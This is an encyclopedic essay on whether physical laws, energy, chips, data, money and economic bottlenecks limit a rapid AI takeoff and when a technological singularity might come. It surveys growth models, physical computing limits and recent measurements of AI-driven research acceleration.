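# Physical, economic and resource limits on rapid AI takeoff and on the date of a technological singularity

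## What a rapid takeoff is, and which limits are said to prevent it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which self-improving technology changes the world faster than people can follow. Most current versions of the idea concern artificial intelligence (AI). Once AI systems can do the research that produces better AI, each generation helps build the next and progress may speed up. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and it is rapid if it lasts a few years or less. Critics argue that a shortage of energy, chips, data, money or time will slow or stop the process.

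The British mathematician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965, in a paper published as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that the singularity would come in 2045.

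Good's date has passed, and Vinge's window ends in about four years. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He said the forecast could fail if hardware leveled off because engineers could not automate the design work that increasingly complex machines require.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows with a series of growth models that a machine able to design a better machine need not cause an intelligence explosion, which Good wrote would "unquestionably" follow. Each further improvement may be harder than the last, or may require something that the machine cannot supply itself. The paper therefore distinguishes three things that Good's argument treats as one. AI research is automatable when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at equal cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining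 when AI keeps speeding up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. An intelligence explosion, in the paper's strict sense, is growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

The philosopher Dan Williams sets out the current form of the rapid-takeoff view in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). On this view, AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the most capable people, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. Researchers at Forethought, an institute in Oxford, wrote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Williams is a sceptic, but he thinks the best objections concern the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

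### Three feedback loops

AI companies use computing power, or compute, to make models (training compute), test research ideas (experiment compute) and run finished models (inference compute). Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so researchers often measure effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, defines the gain in effective compute between two models as the factor by which a team would have had to increase compute to match the later model with the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

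*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which growth in effective compute could lead to further growth. The loops have different requirements and run at different speeds.

The software loop needs only existing chips. AI finds better algorithms, better training data and better ways to use a finished model, and the resulting model continues the search. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Improvements made after training take much less time. If this loop alone produces accelerating progress, the result is called a software intelligence explosion.

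In the second loop, AI improves chips by taking over the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Existing factories then produce better chips, and sometimes more of them. Production of a new design can begin within weeks, but fitting new technology into factories takes months. Davidson and his co-authors estimate, based on the yearly doubling of Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, that printing as many chips as the world already has might take a year.

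The third loop is physical: robots mine materials and build and run factories, which make more chips and robots. A new chip factory takes years to build. If this loop extends to power plants and industry in general, it becomes an industrial explosion, in which an economy grows by building more of itself.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in this order because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies hold the data on it, while robotics has advanced slowly. They also expect the early loops to shorten the waits in the later ones. If the software loop turns out too weak to accelerate, the other two could still produce a takeoff that starts at the pace of 2020–2024 and becomes very fast later. An objection to the software loop therefore does not by itself rule out a singularity, although it may move the date a long way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once discussed takeoffs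 lasting minutes, hours or days. Davidson and colleagues take an intelligence explosion seriously, but they think takeoffs this fast are very unlikely because compute is limited and training takes months.

### Exponential growth and growth that speeds up

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles at regular intervals, and faster than exponentially when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues express the difference as an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by one per cent. Suppose algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent while human labour and hardware stay the same. If the rate at which researchers add to efficiency then rises by less than one per cent, progress fizzles out. If it rises by exactly one per cent, growth is exponential, and if it rises by more, growth is faster than exponential.

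If this elasticity is constant at ε, each doubling takes 2^(1−ε) times as long as the last. The table shows how many years a quantity takes to reach a given multiple of its starting level if the first doubling takes one year.

| Multiple of the starting level | Each doubling takes 25% longer (ε ≈ 0.68) | Every doubling takes a year (ε = 1) | Each doubling takes 20% less time (ε ≈ 1.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
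| 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 5 | 3.4 |
| about 1,000 | 33 | 10 | 4.5 |
| about 1 million | 343 | 20 | 4.9 |

The three columns are hard to tell apart in the first two or three years, which is one reason people can look at the same data and disagree. In the last column, infinitely many doublings take a total of five years. At that date the formula gives infinity, which is the singularity in its mathematical sense. No real quantity becomes infinite, because some input runs short first and the elasticity falls. The explosion then turns out to be a temporary spurt, though it may be a very large one.

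A takeoff can be rapid even if the growth rate does not keep rising. Replacing human researchers with AI could speed up progress once, by a large factor, after which growth would continue at the new rate. Ordinary exponential growth is also fast if the doubling time is short. The economist Noah Smith points out on his blog, Noahpinion, that AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve in about three years, and that nobody counts this as an intelligence explosion.

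### Caps, delays and effects

Some limits cap growth permanently, while others only delay it. Limits also differ in whether they restrict what AI can do or what it changes in the world.

Suppose an AI system designs in one afternoon a drug that would have taken chemists ten years, and the clinical trials then take six years. Nobody lives longer because of the drug during those six years, so the death rate stays flat. The trials delay the benefit but don't limit its size, and they don't affect the system's ability to design drugs. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the flat death rate that AI has reached its ceiling.

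The distinctions blur in practice, because slow change in the rest of the world can also slow AI progress. AI needs chips, which come from factories that have to be built. Customers' money pays for the next round of compute, so slow adoption can hold back the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their richer models. They also consider a gap in the other direction, where AI becomes very good at a narrow range of tasks that improve AI but much less good at the wider range the economy depends on.

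Whether a delay matters depends on the question. A power station that takes eight years to build has little bearing on whether a singularity ever comes, but for a forecast that ends in 2030 it is effectively a cap. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that better software alone could multiply effective compute about a trillionfold before it met physical limits, though they call this figure very rough. If they are even roughly right, the caps are far off and the date depends mostly on the delays.

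### The objections by kind

- Physical law is the one certain source of caps. Signals cannot outrun light, computation gives off heat, and the Earth receives a finite amount of sunlight. The dispute is about how far away these limits lie.
- Energy and materials usually act as delays, since people can open mines and build power stations. They come closer to a cap if each further tonne or kilowatt takes more and more work to obtain. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has historically more than made up for scarce raw materials.
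- Chips are scarce in the short run because new factories take years. They may constrain even the software loop. If research ideas need large experiments, a million automated researchers would have to queue for the same machines.
- Data could limit ability directly, if models need more high-quality examples than people have produced. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on both sides, including a finding that most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further.
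- Money runs short if each step costs more than the last and investors stop paying before the returns arrive. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has come at a higher price.
- Research may get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. Smith reduces the argument over an intelligence explosion to whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.
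- Slow institutions, such as regulators, courts and firms with settled habits, mostly limit AI's effect on the world. A government that halts training or refuses permission for a data centre limits ability as well.

### When one input can replace another

According to several of these objections, AI makes one input abundant while another stays scarce, and the scarce input limits output. How much it does so depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. When σ is high, one input easily replaces the other.

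The usual formula treats σ as constant:

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, X is the abundant input, Z is the scarce one, and a is the weight on X, a number between 0 and 1. The formula raises each input to the power ρ, takes the weighted average of the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. It is undefined at σ = 1, so economists use its limit there, Y = X^a · Z^(1−a).

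In research, X could be the work of AI systems and Z the compute for experiments. In this example, the two have equal weight, both start at 1, and only X grows.

| σ | Output when X is 100 | Output when X is 1 million | Ceiling as X grows without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,500 | none |

Any value of σ below 1 produces a ceiling, but the ceiling can be high. At 0.5, a million times more AI work only doubles output, while at 0.9 the same increase multiplies output by 88, still far below the ceiling. Doubling Z also doubles the ceiling, so it is a true cap only where nobody can obtain more of the scarce input. Two of the main disputes depend heavily on σ: whether the tasks that AI cannot do will hold back the whole economy, and whether AI research can speed up without more compute.

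### AI in late 2026

In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model, and according to Williams others have since verified it independently. Williams also cites *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), which found that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Models are weaker at judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

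Research is only partly automated, and people remain central to it. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The most direct evidence of a feedback loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes its finding that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders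 cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The pace can double even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. In September, Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation on public data that the feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seemed to be strengthening. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. However, METR changed its view of those bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has no confidence in this conclusion.

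## The argument from physical law and a finite planet

Every computer takes up space, draws power and gives off heat, however good its software. Critics who start from this fact point out that repeated doubling quickly exhausts any finite supply, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. They give equal weight to rising costs, which they expect well before the supply runs out because people use the richest ores, the cheapest energy and the easiest designs first.

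### The ceilings on any computer

Ordinary computers constantly erase information, because many of their operations take in more bits than they put out. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov's 2014 review of the barriers facing computer hardware, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*, reports that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. Reversible computing avoids the limit by keeping all its inputs, so it erases nothing. Markov describes superconducting circuits that dissipated less than Landauer's minimum at very low temperatures, but they apparently don't work at large sizes.

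Physics also limits the speed of computation. The physicist Seth Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe* that a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd applied this rule to a one-kilogram computer that turns its whole mass into usable energy. It would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of a billion kelvin.

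Lloyd compared this machine with the computers of his day, which performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second. If computing power kept doubling every two years, a broad form of Moore's law, computers would match the machine in about 250 years, though he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* puts the limit a thousand times lower for parallel computation and a billion times lower for serial computation. At the same rate of doubling, computers would reach these lower limits about 20 and 60 years sooner, respectively.

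The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman concluded that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could not sustain Moore's law for more than 600 years, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), an essay on the end of exponential growth. Krauss later said that humanity has less than 400 years of such growth left, partly because computing power had already been doubling for a century.

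These periods depend on how fast computing power grows, because physics fixes only the number of doublings that remain. Lloyd's forty factors of ten are about 133 doublings, which would take 22 years if computing power doubled every two months. A ceiling centuries away at today's pace is therefore no evidence against a rapid takeoff, since a fast enough takeoff would reach it much sooner.

### Energy use and waste heat

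World energy use has grown by 2–3% a year for about a century. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Thomas Murphy assumes a rate of 2.3%, which multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. Energy use would rise from 18 terawatts today to about 100 in 2100 and 1,000 in 2200. In just over 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and in 1,300 years it would exceed the entire output of the Sun. Murphy uses these figures to show that the extrapolation is absurd, and he expects growth in energy use to end much sooner.

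Nuclear fusion would not remove the problem. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space. Murphy finds the temperature at which the heat leaving equals the heat arriving:

T = [(F(1 − α) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

F is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share of it that the Earth reflects (0.293), and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiation. p is human energy use divided by the area of the disc that the Earth presents to the Sun, and was about 0.11 watts per square metre in 2000. The 33 degrees at the end account for the greenhouse effect. The table applies the formula at Murphy's growth rate and at a doubling every year, a much faster rate that an industrial explosion might produce.

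| Energy use relative to 2000 | Years at 2.3% growth | Years if use doubles annually | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 100 | 3.3 | 0.07 °C |
| 100 times | 200 | 6.6 | 0.7 °C |
| 1,000 times | 300 | 10 | 7 °C |
| 10,000 times | 400 | 13.3 | 54 °C |
| about 19,000 times | 427 | 14.2 | 85 °C (water boils) |

Waste heat does not affect any forecast for this century if energy use grows at its historical rate, but it becomes a serious problem within a decade if energy use doubles every year. Solar panels on the ground would ease the problem, because they mostly capture energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, but land would eventually run short. An earlier calculation by Murphy, which the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises, found that panels would cover all land in under 350 years at 2.3% annual growth, or after about twelve doublings. An industrial explosion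 on Earth would therefore reach its limit after about that many doublings, unless industry moved into space.

Murphy then argues that the economy must stop growing too. World output has grown by about 3% a year, of which roughly 2 percentage points came from using more energy and 1 point from using less energy per dollar. Efficiency can't improve for ever. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum.

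Output could still grow through activities that need few resources, such as counselling or trading art. If these made up half the economy when physical growth ended, and total output kept growing tenfold per century, food, energy and materials together would account for 5% of the economy after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred. Murphy finds this implausible because people can't do without these goods, and if they became almost free, one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He therefore expects their share to settle at some minimum, at which point the rest of the economy would stop growing too. If that minimum were 25%, a figure he calls arbitrary, the economy would double once more and then stop growing.

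Murphy's argument concerns a fixed supply, so food isn't a counterexample. The share of income that rich countries spend on food has fallen a long way without anyone cornering the market, but the supply of food was growing at the time. The argument has limited relevance to AI, though, because it doesn't restrict how capable AI can become. Murphy himself says that innovation could continue after output stops growing.

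### S-curves and ecological limits

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that technologies grow along S-curves, as animal populations do. Growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off as it nears a ceiling. On this view, people who predict a singularity have mistaken the early part of an S-curve for endless exponential growth.

In the standard S-curve, the logistic, the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial rate, N the present level and K the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of r, and at 10% it is 90%. Early data are therefore almost useless for estimating the ceiling. Modis may well be right about the shape of the curve, but the shape alone doesn't give a date or a ceiling.

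The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay examines economic data for signs of the slowdown. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s and, three doublings later, by about 3.5%. Until the 1960s, three doublings had always brought faster growth, apart from brief fluctuations. The essay concludes that the growth rate may already have peaked, but treats this as one of several possibilities. The economist Robin Hanson instead sees the history of growth as a series of jumps to much faster rates. He expects another jump within about seventy years, to an economy that doubles every one to two weeks. He also accepts that growth must end, since the galaxy contains a finite number of atoms.

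Kent Peacock of the University of Lethbridge sees a nearer danger in carbon emissions and the loss of species. In *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity* (2017), he argues that technology depends on a healthy biosphere and that singularity theorists such as Kurzweil greatly underestimate these risks. He warns against counting on hypothetical advances in AI to solve these problems, because only human ingenuity has a record of doing so.

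Murphy raises a similar concern, citing *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report in which most computer model runs ended in collapse before 2100, often around the middle of the 21st century. Economists heavily criticized the report, but Murphy says events so far have not departed significantly from the runs that end in collapse.

Ecological damage could disrupt power grids, mines and chip factories within the next twenty years, so this argument applies to the period that most AI forecasts cover, but it doesn't set a cap. A takeoff in the next few years would need those systems to last only a few more years, so Peacock's argument is stronger against forecasts for the middle of the century.

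### Dettmers and Fu on today's chips

Tim Dettmers, who studies efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, applies the physical argument to current hardware in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He takes artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can do everything people can, including physical work.

Dettmers's premise is that computation is physical. A chip has to move data to where it calculates before it can combine them. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed for the calculation, but he says the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance. Chips keep data in small memories near the calculating units, and the larger of these memories are slower because the data have further to travel. Memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Engineers could easily add far more arithmetic units, but the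 memory couldn't supply them with data.

Markov's review supports the premise. Conventional chips lose 30–60% of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. A chip's capacity grows with its area or volume, but the number of connections to it can grow only with the length of its edge or the area of its surface.

Dettmers concludes that GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, reached their best performance per cost around 2018. He says the gains since then have come from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and shorter number formats. A chip that stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16 moves half as much data, and the newest chips use 4. He expects improvements in how chips work together in racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

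Dettmers combines this with a rule that steady progress requires exponentially growing resources. For years, better chips offset that growth, so AI companies made steady progress at roughly steady cost. Without better chips, the cost grows exponentially, and Dettmers expects scaling to last one or perhaps two more years. The rule would also apply to a superintelligence. He also thinks the transformer, the design behind most language models, is already close to the physical optimum, which would leave a superintelligence little to improve.

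Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, published a reply within days, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises. State-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the unused capacity. Fu adds that today's models lag behind the available hardware, because companies trained them on older chips and have yet to make full use of clusters of 100,000 or more new ones.

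Fu is right that there is room for improvement, but going from 20% to full use would be a fivefold gain, with no further gain of that kind possible. Some of the capacity is also idle because arithmetic units are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes. The two differ less about AI's present usefulness. In *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), their January debate on the MAD Podcast, Dettmers told listeners to use AI agents or be left behind.

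Recent measurements count against Dettmers's claim that chips peaked in 2018. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* found that Nvidia's B300 chip did twelve times as much work per dollar as its H100 when running a language model. That gain reflects both four years of hardware progress and a change from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the 4-bit format speeds up running models by up to 3 times and training by up to 1.9 times. Dividing twelve by three leaves a fourfold improvement in four years, or a doubling every two years. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different methods and Nvidia sells the chips.

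Dettmers could still count faster memory among the one-off gains. His point about number formats is strong, because a number needs at least one bit and 4-bit formats can therefore be halved at most twice more. His forecast for scaling runs until the end of 2027. So far the evidence is against it, because METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up since October 2025.

### How much room remains

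Most people who expect a takeoff accept that physical limits exist but think they are far away. The two sides debate this under *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, a forum post by the user hippke. Hippke assumes that Landauer's limit holds, that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it, and that algorithms eventually stop improving, and concludes that growth in ability would probably break down before a singularity.

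Commenters replied that these assumptions imply growth must eventually end, but that it could end well beyond human ability. One of them would call it a singularity if AI far surpassed human intelligence in a week and then stopped improving after ten doublings. Hippke answered that nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than people can exist.

Dettmers thinks human brains, at least, have reached their limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed her own brain and her child's if both were larger. That may be true, but a data centre can draw as much power as its owners can buy.

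In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how far AI is from those limits, measured in factors of ten of effective compute. They call it a rough research note and set aside regulation and other human constraints.

- For software they arrive at about 13 factors of ten. They take the learning of a human lifetime to involve 10²⁴ calculations and assume that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would need 10²⁹. If each calculation were equally useful, matching the brain's efficiency would save five factors of ten. They add 4 to 12 more because AI could learn from better data than people do and use better algorithms than the brain. This gives a range of 9 to 17, with 13 in the middle.
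- Present chip technology has about 2 factors of ten left. This figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI, which estimates that chips of the current kind could do about 200 times as many calculations per joule.
- If chips of any kind could approach Landauer's limit, the total for hardware would be about 6. A joule is enough to erase 3 × 10²⁰ bits, and a calculation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten, so the maximum is 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³.
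- Making more chips could add about 5. AI's share of the world's electricity could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now uses. Capturing all the Sun's light from space would add another 9.

The software estimate is the weakest. Eight of its 13 factors of ten come from a judgment about how far AI could surpass the brain. Eight is the midpoint of the judgment's range, which itself spans eight factors of ten. The other five are the current gap between AI and the brain, and they depend on a guess about the size of one model. If AI matched human ability with 10²⁷ calculations, that gap would be three factors of ten instead of five.

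A commenter replying to hippke noted that a human brain uses only about 3 megawatt-hours of energy in its first twenty years. Hippke objected that a child starts with a genome that evolution took millions of years to produce. The brain proves that physics permits such efficient learning, but researchers may need a very long search to find an algorithm that matches it.

The figure of 6 for hardware is firmer, because it comes from a physical law and a measurable starting point. It is still optimistic as a practical target, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits and real chips also use energy to move them. Davidson and colleagues note that reversible computing could in principle go beyond the limit, but Markov's examples suggest that this is a long way off.

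### The next twenty years

Even if software alone increased effective compute tenfold every year, 13 factors of ten would last 13 years, and AI would meet most definitions of a takeoff long before then. This conclusion holds even if the estimate is much too high. With no allowance for improving on the brain, software could still multiply effective compute by a hundred thousand, or by a thousand with the lower guess for model size. The ceilings of Lloyd and of Krauss and Starkman are much higher, so they are little help in predicting whether a takeoff will happen in this period.

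The limit of present chip technology is much closer. If energy efficiency doubled every two years, the 200-fold improvement that Epoch AI considers possible would be used up in about 15 years, around 2041. Dettmers expects the useful gains to end much sooner. Both dates call for caution, because Markov's review describes earlier forecasts that were wrong in each direction. Optical theory once suggested that the lasers used in chip factories could not print features smaller than about 69 nanometres, yet engineers used the same lasers to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation. The industry's roadmap, however, predicted 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz.

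If chips stop improving, AI companies can still buy more of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, so its use could grow roughly a hundredfold before it needed a large part of the present supply. How quickly it could grow depends on power stations, factories and money.

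## The argument that growth is held back by whatever AI cannot do

Many economists accept that AI may soon do a lot of work at almost no cost, yet expect the economy to grow only slightly faster. They argue that an economy needs many kinds of work, and that the kinds AI can't do will limit total output.

The idea goes back to William Baumol, an economist who compared the performing arts with manufacturing in the 1960s. A string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Mozart's day, while a factory worker now produces far more per hour. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay to keep them from leaving for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying both, a growing share of spending goes to work whose productivity rises slowly, and the whole economy's growth slows towards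 the rate at which that work improves.

### From cost disease to weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built Baumol's effect into a model of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which Cunningham and colleagues name as a founding work in the economics of recursive self-improvement. In the model, the economy combines many tasks, and machines take them over one by one. Because the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, spending shifts to the tasks that people still do as automated tasks become cheap. Growth can therefore stay steady through decades of automation. If machines take over every task in both research and production, however, growth can explode.

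Charles Jones of Stanford now puts the argument in terms of weak links, the slowly improving tasks that limit overall output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer does the calculation instantly.

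Jones also points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and that electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate for long (his essay is summarized in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Perhaps the economy needed all these inventions just to keep growth from slowing, and AI will be the next such invention.

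### How much free work is worth

The constant-elasticity formula becomes simple when the elasticity σ is 0.5. If AI does a share s of the tasks, X is the output of those tasks and Z the output of the rest, total output is

Y = 1 / (s/X + (1 − s)/Z)

Suppose X and Z both start at 1, so that Y is 1. If AI makes its share of the tasks free, X grows without limit, s/X falls to zero, and output rises to 1/(1 − s). Making 2% of tasks free therefore multiplies output by 1.02, making half of them free multiplies it by 2, and making 90% free multiplies it by 10. The same is true of a job with ten one-hour steps. If nine steps become instant, the job takes one hour and the worker finishes ten times as many jobs in the same time.

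For other elasticities (σ) below 1, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) derives a multiplier of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is the tasks' share of total costs, which economists can observe.

| Share of tasks made free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5, and workers move to the remaining tasks | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
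| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add at most a few per cent to output. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that all the work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of the economy. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, making all of that work free would raise output by less than a fifth.

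Output has a ceiling as long as some fixed share of the tasks needs people, so only the bottom row, where that share is zero, has no ceiling. Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating the first half of all tasks doubles output, while going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies it by ten.

The fourth column uses a formula from *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Jones and Tonetti's examples hold the output of the remaining tasks fixed. But if AI takes over 90% of tasks, the people who did them can move to the other 10%, which then have ten times as many workers, and total output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. A hundredfold is the upper end, since people may be less productive in their new work, as a programmer might be in nursing. Still, the smaller figures leave out a real gain from workers changing tasks,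 though Jones and Tonetti do let workers move in their simulations of the future.

The argument depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Economists have estimated how easily capital replaces labour in general, and Jones and Tonetti cite results from about 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms that replace workers with machines are partly automating new tasks, which makes substitution look easier than it is. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a survey of estimates that range from 0.45 to 0.87.

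One piece of indirect evidence favours the lower values. The share of American business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers easily replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on them as they got cheaper.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving their machines, at least 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did. The main weakness is that they relied on ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated and when. If automation ran at half the speed in ChatGPT's answers, the 3.6-point minimum falls to 0.1.

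They then let automation produce ideas, which lead to more automation, and run the model twice. In the first run, machines keep improving at the pace of American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second run, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones gives 13% for 2040.

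In the second run, growth explodes slowly. It starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the historical average, so the run is hardly as pessimistic as critics say economists are. For the first run, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. The two paths look the same for 75 years, so economic statistics may be of little use for predicting which future is coming.

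### Looking for an explosion in the statistics

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, nevertheless searched the statistics for signs of an approaching growth explosion in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper later published in a journal (Nordhaus 2021). He asked what would happen if information technology could easily replace other inputs. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a typical simulation held the number of workers constant, improved capital by 10% a year and set the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. Growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation never changed.

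Nordhaus derived six predictions from this model, and the data contradicted four. Productivity growth and wage growth had slowed rather than risen, the capital stock had not grown faster than output, and capital goods in general had not become dramatically cheaper. In line with the other two predictions, capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that they would need about a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes as not before 2100.

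According to Jones and Tonetti's paper, capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. This was faster than before, but at that pace the share would take another 150 years to reach 100%. The share of income that goes to computers has fallen, which is direct evidence against Nordhaus's assumption of easy substitution.

These tests are good evidence against the claim that ordinary progress in computing was already moving the economy towards a singularity. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can take over whole occupations, because no such AI existed when Nordhaus collected his data. If most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks, both sides should expect slow growth before then.

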